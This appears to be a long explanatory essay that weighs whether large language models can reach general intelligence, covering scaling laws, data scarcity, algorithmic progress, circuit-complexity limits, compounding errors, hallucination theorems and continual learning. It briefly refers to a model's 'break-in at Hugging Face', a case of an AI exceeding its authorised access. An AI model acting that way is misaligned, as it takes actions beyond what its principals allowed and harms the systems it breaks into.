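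The case for diminishing returns is stronger for pretraining alone. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own AI company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform what models could do.

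OpenAI's figures support this for the period he was describing. As thezvi notes, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But the loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and an internal model has gone lower. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

The curve rests on only a small amount of held-out data, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement. The fall in loss also may not be due to size alone. OpenAI credits long-term research as well as investment in computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Sutskever may therefore have been right that the field needed research, but too pessimistic about what research could still get out of pretraining.

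### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that, to make the best use of computation, weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. By one of their methods, a model with a trillion weights should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights on 292 trillion. The larger figure is nearly 20 times the 15 trillion tokens in the example from Morris and colleagues.

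Good text is scarcer than text in general, and Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to hold only for models trained on their data no more than once, so a developer who repeats text is working outside the conditions of that research.

This seriously limits scaling up the original recipe, and it would limit AGI if models could learn only from human-written text. Reward training avoids the limit because the model learns from its own attempts, but there are too few problems to train on outside fields where answers are easy to check. Developers can also find ways for models to learn more from the same text.

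### Progress without a fixed recipe

Chinchilla is an early example of algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same computation. It used about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many weights and trained on over four times as many tokens. It scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of Shukla's exam. Developers had been building models too large for their data. GPT-3, for example, had trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Correcting this imbalance was a better plan than building even larger models with the same ratio of tokens to weights.

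Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast such improvements add up. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, to compare models that had never taken the same test, and then combined the scores with data on training computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same level. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take under 5 × 10²³ three years later.

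The estimate is uncertain. An earlier one put progress in pretraining up to 2023 at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year, based on the model that needed the least compute to reach each level, and includes training after pretraining. Reaching a level may be easier once someone else has reached it, so this range probably overstates progress at the frontier.

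Evidence from inside the companies is consistent with Ho's result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most ten times what Shukla assumed for Claude 4.1. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning, though someone replied that the very largest models may have used more.

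The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled within a year. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or model can grade.

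Computation still matters, and it is hard to separate from algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so a developer needs scale to benefit from them. Researchers also need processors to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore models investment in computation as a source of better algorithms, so a slowdown in that investment would also slow algorithmic progress.

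The balance also varies by subject. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) evaluated thousands of models on six benchmarks and estimated the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining. On four of the six, estimates from earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising, as one would expect if newer training methods help most where a verifier can check the answer.

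Premise 3 therefore describes something developers have not been doing for several years. They have changed the ratio of data to weights, the architecture, the training after pretraining and how much the model reasons when it is used. A forecast that extends the curve of any one recipe leaves out the next change. But another change is not guaranteed, because more spending does not bring proportionally more new ideas.

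### What speed alone buys

In the recall argument, speed is unimportant. To test that, suppose developers stopped improving a model and only ran it faster or in more copies. At 100 times its original speed, it could do a year's work in under four days. It could also make many more attempts at each problem. The value of those extra attempts depends on the problem's length and on what a verifier can check.

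A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts. If a verifier can recognise the success, a few hundred attempts are usually enough, so speed can make up for low accuracy. The 1,000-step proof would take roughly 10⁴⁶ attempts, which is too many for speed to help. A trillion copies, each making a million attempts a second since the Big Bang, would have made only about 4 × 10³⁵.

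If the verifier can instead check every step as the model takes it, the model only has to retry the failed step, not the whole attempt, and it needs only about 1,111 tries to get through 1,000 steps. Real problems usually fall between these two cases. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem.

Extra attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero. Shukla gives the example of a dog that excels at catching a frisbee but will never learn general relativity, and a thousand faster dogs would do no better. Copies of one model also share its weights, and therefore many of its errors, so a thousand of them may give the same wrong answer.

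Faster thinking does not shorten the time spent waiting for other things. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a research project, a system that does the rest 100 times faster finishes the whole project 4.8 times faster, and even infinite speed would raise that only to five times. In a field with almost no waiting, such as pure mathematics, the same system could do nearly a century of work in a year, if it were capable of the work at all.

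## Do mathematical proofs rule it out?

Several researchers have tried to prove that LLMs, or computers in general, cannot solve some problems no matter how fast they run. A valid proof applies to every system that meets its assumptions, so most of the disagreement is about whether real models meet them.

### What can a model work out in one pass?

A longer prompt gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel but no extra layers, so the transformer can't carry out a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

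In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. They proved that a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)d

can do whatever a transformer with d layers does, where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The length of the text, n, does not appear in the formula. A longer text needs a larger circuit but not a deeper one. The proof assumes that the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such shallow circuits can solve TC⁰.

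TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists, so one pass is not limited to looking things up. But it probably leaves out some simple tasks whose steps must happen in order. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and the prompt lists the positions to swap: 1 with 2, 2 with 5, 3 with 4, 5 with 1. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends up at 1. No transformer can track the ball in one pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody had proved them different when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

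The limits are less clear for other tasks. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of one topic depends on a tree of earlier topics, and leaves open whether ordinary transformers can work this out in one pass.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers might handle quite long lists in one pass if it learned that method in training.

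More importantly, the limit applies only to a model that answers immediately. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new token requires only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
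|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log n | Slightly more, at most | No clear example |
| About n | At least every task that needs only a fixed number of states | Following the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving a set of linear equations |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. A Turing machine can in turn imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on written steps can imitate any Turing machine, so in principle they can compute whatever any computer can.

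This theory also helps explain the experiments in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Every dot is the same, so the model can process them all at once, like a longer prompt. Dots therefore add no depth and can't replace a written record of where the ball is.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of steps may be too many to be practical. The models that failed at a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi could in principle have followed the algorithm, so the theorems don't prove that LLMs reason well. But they do show that fixed depth doesn't rule out AGI for a model that can write out its work, much as a person who can't follow 1,000 swaps at a glance can follow them with a pencil.

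### Do small errors make long answers hopeless?

Yann LeCun has argued in lectures since 2023 that writing one token at a time dooms LLMs on long answers. He also thinks they learn too little about the physical world, but this argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

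(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. A model that writes "that can't be right" and goes back breaks the last assumption. Suppose a model that is on course goes wrong at 1% of steps, and one that is off course notices and recovers at 10% of steps. In the long run, the share of time it spends on course is

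0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

This is as true after a million steps as after a thousand. The exponential decline returns only if some errors can't be corrected. If one error in 100 were uncorrectable, the chance of avoiding all such errors would be about 90% over 1,000 steps but 0.005% over 100,000. LeCun's formula therefore reasonably describes errors the model never notices.

The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had about 17 million lines, shows how much checking can achieve. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million risk of an unfixable error, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 24 million.

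LeCun's argument did describe a real weakness of earlier agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that these agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

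GPT-5's chances of success varied widely among tasks of similar length, which would not happen if errors struck at random at a constant rate. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR normally runs each task six times. With a constant error rate, fewer than 7% of these tasks would give the same result all six times, but about two-thirds did. The task's requirements evidently mattered more than the number of chances GPT-5 had to make a mistake, so trying again is unlikely to fix many of the failures.

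A statistical check in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) points to the same conclusion. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did rise with length, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30.

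METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour work week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon. By LeCun's formula, the error rate would have to fall to about a seventeenth of GPT-5's for a model to finish tasks that long. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and mostly estimated the human times for the new ones. But it does show that we can't assume a model's error rate in one year will hold in the next.

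Real work goes less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success rates of agents on its own research tasks:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. October's 46% would become 21%, and March's 23% would become 5%. The actual rates for the longer tasks were much higher. Success again depended on the kind of task as well as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

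Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to estimate how long a task can be for agents to succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is a strong objection to reading METR's horizons as a measure of ordinary work, but it doesn't support the compounding-error formula. By that formula, a system that succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks should succeed at about 8% of three-hour tasks, far below OpenAI's 46%. Agents' success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

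Correction also depends on someone or something noticing the error, which is harder when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and every model had been clearly below the standard a year earlier. LeCun's argument is most worrying for this kind of work, because an agent may make a mistake early and get no sign of it.

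### Must a model sometimes state falsehoods?

An LLM is said to hallucinate when it presents something false as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no LLM can avoid this completely. They imagine a formal world in which a computable function gives the true answer to every question, and they count any difference between that function and the model's answers as a hallucination. The proof uses a result from learning theory that no model can learn every computable function.

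One can see why with an old technique called a diagonal argument. List all the models and all the questions, then choose the truth so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

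Every model gets at least one answer wrong, however long the list is. This "truth" is computable, because a program could fill in the last row by running each model and reversing its answer.

The argument relies only on the fact that a computer can run language models, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator or a system built on some future design. If a person's answers are also computable, it applies to people too, yet nobody concludes from it that people lack general intelligence. Exempting people would require showing that human thought is not computable, which is a much larger claim.

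The proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong, or about what. The correct answers in the proof depend on the models' own answers, and people have little reason to ask questions like that. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost never come up. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes in its title between whether errors are inevitable and how often they occur.

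Xu and colleagues' definition also differs from the ordinary meaning of "hallucination", because it counts "I don't know" as one whenever the true answer is something else. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. The practical question is how much a model can answer while keeping false statements rare.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none, and their analysis covers models that reason or search for information. For example, a model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

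A person who had never met Kalai would be in the same position, but would probably say so. Whether a model does depends partly on how people score its answers. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, even a one-in-365 guess is better than "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance of being right, so the model should answer only when p is above 75%. Kalai's birthday remains unknown to it either way, but it no longer has a reason to invent one.

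Outside checks also help, because they let a system withhold answers that fail the check. An LLM that reports only proofs that Lean accepts will leave many questions unanswered, but it won't report an invalid proof unless Lean itself has a fault. Such checks don't exempt the system from Xu's theorem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to mean that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations and will always need aids such as document search or human review. But a model combined with a search program is still a computable system, so the theorem applies to the combination too.

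Some theorems define hallucination as almost the opposite of recall. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is a statement that could come from the source of the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something not in Wikipedia. Claude's operator without invariant subspaces would have counted as a hallucination, although it is correct. A system that never hallucinated by this standard could never discover anything, so the standard is a poor test of whether a model can become generally intelligent.

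### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, bears more directly on AGI. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that creating a human-like system by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows far too quickly as the problem gets larger.

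Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem they studied. A learner receives examples of situations, each paired with what a person did. It must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour a little more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in s. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so with a margin of one percentage point, the learner's program needs to succeed only 2% of the time. The learner doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

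Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a method that could do this could also tell perfectly predictable data from data that no program can predict better than chance, a problem known to be intractable. They conclude that no practical learning method can produce human-like intelligence. The theorem looks very strong because the requirement is so weak.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The intractable problem covers data with any pattern at all, including patterns as well hidden as the key to a good cipher. A learner that had to cope with all of them would fail. But human behaviour is one particular source of data, with a lot of regularity that a learner can use, and the proof would have to show that learning from this source is also hard.

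Language models give some reason to think it isn't, at least for writing. Chinchilla typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%, whereas a blind guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with size, and predicting text is only one kind of human behaviour. But anyone who argues that learners can't beat chance on human data needs to explain how language models do so.

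Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of a particular learning system, which make some patterns much easier for it to find than others. The experiments with simulated orbits are a small example of the second obstacle, since the same general type of network represented Newton's forces only after researchers changed its set-up.

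Even a repaired proof might not rule out AGI, because a system can do a person's work without behaving like one. In ARC Prize's games, for example, Astra behaved unlike people by using half as many actions, which hardly makes it less capable.

### Arguments against every computer

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer can match human understanding of mathematics. He began with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Let F be a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

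Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that G is true even though F can't prove it, so no F can completely describe how mathematicians reason. He concluded that human understanding is not computation and looked for its source in the quantum physics of the brain.

The usual objection is that the mathematician knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. A complete description of human mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and nobody could be sure it was consistent just by thinking about it. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in 1902.

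People could be computable systems that sometimes make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out. LLMs also make mistakes, so a consistent set of axioms doesn't describe them well either. Like mathematicians, LLMs can assume that a formal system F is consistent and work out what follows. Few open problems resemble G, the Gödel sentence that F can't prove. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would probably fit inside a formal system that mathematicians already assume is consistent.

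Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith instead base their argument on the complexity of the brain. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) summarises the argument of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They claim that the brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They argue that no such model of a complex system is possible, so AGI is impossible too. They say that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last few states and that averaging over time and space loses information about it, so statistical methods can't capture it.

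Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replies that they have shown at most that current mathematics can't do this. Ruling out every future kind of model would take a further proof, which they don't give. He also points out that an authority on complex systems whom they cite says these systems are algorithmic and that people can understand them.

His reply to the claim about emulation seems stronger still. AI researchers mostly want a system that does what people can do, whether or not it does it the same way. Stockfish plays better chess than any person, and it has no model of a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a machine that replaces people in complex natural settings would need exact predictions, but people manage there without them. Rapaport gives the example of self-driving cars, which would be worth having if they caused fewer serious accidents than human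 drivers, even if nobody could prove them perfectly safe. Human intelligence also covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall within it.

If Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith were right, their conclusions would apply to every computer program, whether it recalled answers, reasoned from axioms or learned from experience. Their arguments therefore do not support the claim that LLMs in particular fail because they only recall. Landgrebe and Smith also conclude that a singularity is impossible because AGI is impossible, but this does not follow if recursive self-improvement can happen without AGI.

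## Can a model with fixed weights learn as people do?

Critics can accept that models reason, and that no theorem rules it out, and still object that a model learns nothing from the work it does. A new employee may be of little use in the first week and very valuable after a year, but an LLM starts every job with the weights it had when its developer released it.

Riemer and Peter base much of their argument on this. They add that an AI agent doesn't hold its own goal, because the harness stores the goal outside the model and feeds it back in at every step. People learn constantly by acting and sensing the results, and their goals come from their bodies and needs.

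Riemer and Peter note that the break-in at Hugging Face left the model's weights unchanged. During the break-in, the model could still use what it found at one step to choose the next, because the record was in its context window. It is harder to say how much of what it finds a model can keep.

### Habits without memories

Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which holds facts and events a person can recall, from implicit memory, which holds skills and habits. The patient Henry Molaison, known as H.M., showed how separate the two are. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

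Park (2026), in *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, argues that LLMs have only implicit memory. They learn gradually from many examples, by correcting prediction errors, and spread what they learn over many weights. A prompt then triggers a response automatically. The hippocampus, which forms explicit memories, can store an event after one exposure, whether or not the person predicted it. Park holds that long-term planning, complex reasoning and knowing what one knows all depend on explicit memory, and therefore that scaling up LLMs will not produce AGI.

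Park's remedy is a memory that turns each experience into a sparse code, in which only a few of many units are active, and strengthens the connections among those units. If a day at the beach activates units 2, 5 and 9 out of thousands, a later cue that activates only unit 2 also reactivates units 5 and 9. A second table then converts the full code into the original experience. This design is close to a Hopfield network. Park thinks LLMs need a better memory, which differs from the popular argument that they are only memories.

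Park attributes their success to two advantages over animals. Models can learn from more text than anyone could read, and they can fail millions of times in training without being harmed. He expects the second advantage to disappear where answers are hard to check, which fits the pattern of mathematical discoveries so far.

Park's evidence of failure is weaker. ChatGPT-5, now an old model, added up 108 ones and got 120. Park treats such mistakes as signs that a model lacks explicit memory, but he doesn't treat later successes as signs that a model has it, since developers may have trained on similar problems. He does propose a fair test, which is to train a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, but no multiplication problems, and see whether it can multiply.

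The comparison with the brain can also be disputed. Jia and colleagues liken a model's weights to the neocortex, which stores general knowledge, and its external stores to the hippocampus. Park replies that models that learn "A is B" often can't retrieve "B is A", and that models struggle to combine two facts they know. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did combine two facts when it went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital, Austin.

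H.M. could acquire a skill through practice but not remember the lessons. A deployed model with a notes file can record the lessons, but practice doesn't change its weights. H.M. also scored above average on intelligence tests after his operation, so reasoning doesn't require the ability to form new lasting memories. But he couldn't live independently, which shows how much of everyday life depends on that ability.

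### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks it comes from trying things and seeing what happens. An LLM, he argues, learns what a person did in some situation. It can predict what people would say, but it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. His examples of learning without imitation or instruction are infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and squirrels, which learn about the world without being taught.

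Patel objected that people also depend on imitation. He argued that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He also granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

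Reward training already meets part of Sutton's standard, since the model acts and a verifier supplies the consequence, but LLMs still do not learn this way after release. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their prediction that such experience will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data" used in today's systems.

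Sutton and Patel disagree most about whether imitation is a bad starting point. Sutton says researchers who build on human knowledge tend to get stuck with that approach. In a later reply, quoted by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn as Sutton proposes. The proofs of 2026 show how far a model that starts from imitation can go, but they are in mathematics, which Sutton had treated as a separate case.

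LeCun takes a position between the two. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) describes his proposal with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik to combine learning from observation with learning through action. Learning from observation works well with large amounts of data but can't distinguish causes from coincidences. Learning through action can make that distinction, but it takes a huge number of attempts. A third component would control when the system uses each method.

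### What the substitutes keep

Developers have several ways to carry experience forward:

| Method | What it keeps | For how long | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Everything the model has read and written | Until the window fills or the session ends | All of it, unless something else saves it |
| Summary of a long history | The main points | While the harness carries it forward | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
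| Notes | What the model chose to write down | Until someone deletes them | Everything else |
| Retrieval from files | Whole documents | Until someone deletes them | Whatever the search fails to find |
| Periodic retraining | Regularities in the data the developer selects | The life of the new model | Most individual experiences, and the time until the next release |
| Updating weights in use | Changes from recent experience | Until later updates overwrite them | Possibly older knowledge |

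The first four do not change the weights, and their contents affect an answer only when they are in the context window. A model can still learn a great deal this way, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games showed when the harness preserved its reasoning.

Park objects that a retrieval system must decide immediately what is worth storing, while the hippocampus stores first and sorts later. A harness can also store text first and sort it later, because keeping all of it takes little space. The objection is stronger for a robot that takes in video and sound all day. He also points out that a model has no information about what its files contain until a search retrieves some of it, so it may not run the search it needs.

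Notes can also describe a skill without making the reader fluent at it, just as a book about swimming doesn't make its reader a fluent swimmer.

### Do agents improve with practice?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related tasks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. The agent can save effort by remembering what the names mean, but halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

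To separate learning from prior ability, the team ran each system with and without its history and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4% by keeping its whole history in context. When it kept notes instead, it gained 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% at about twice the cost of Sonnet with its whole history. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback exposed them.

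Dedicated memory didn't always do worse than full history. With GPT-5.4, a system called Mem0 had a gain of 20.2%, almost the same as full history. The results also need a human comparison, which is still in progress according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, so nobody knows whether a person would achieve 30% or 90%. The benchmark's leaderboard has no models from the autumn of 2026.

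In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on series of machine-learning problems with 30 minutes for each. Some agents kept their conversation and files from earlier problems, and others started afresh. After a quarter of the time, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience mostly helped agents reach a good solution sooner. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

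Results on a third test have changed quickly. Epoch AI has models play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, many times while keeping notes. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no sign of improvement over as many as 30 games. The models rarely tried different decks of cards, although the choice of deck could double the best possible score. Written advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

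By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one version of the test when it had ten games rather than two, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI then banned the card. The strongest models now do better on average than the median person in Epoch's comparison group, although the best person achieved all 21 objectives.

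A model can get a high score by starting well, so the gain from practice is better evidence of learning. That gain has grown from roughly zero to as many as five objectives within months, even though the weights stay fixed during play. But Epoch AI found that extending the practice to 18 games added little, which suggests that the benefit of notes levels off early.

### Changing the weights in use

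Updating a model's weights after every job sounds like the obvious solution, but new learning can destroy old learning. A model with two weights shows why. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at 0. First it learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and gradient descent moves the weights to (1, 1). Then it learns that (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so the weights become (3, 1). The model now gets the second example right but gives 4 for the first.

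Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it happens on a large scale. The model could have stored both facts, since the weights (3, −1) give both answers correctly. Alternating between the two examples in training would have produced those weights. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes this approach, known as replay, along with two others. One slows changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, and the other adds new parts to the network for new skills. Google's experimental design, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds, so that learning about recent events need not disturb older knowledge.

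Fixed weights are also partly a choice. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A model that learned from each user would behave differently for different people, and a malicious user could try to teach it something harmful.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

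The results published in November are more modest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights without ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the improvements did not build up, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports that New York University researchers, including LeCun, built a system that adjusts its predictions while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected. These experiments show that weights can change usefully outside ordinary training, but they are still far from a commercial model that gets better at a job over a year.

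### How much experience does a child need?

A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. The model in Morris and colleagues' example learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Riemer and Peter's "thousand lifetimes" of reading is, if anything, too low. Someone who read eight hours a day for 70 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 3 billion words, so 11 trillion would take more than 3,500 lifetimes.

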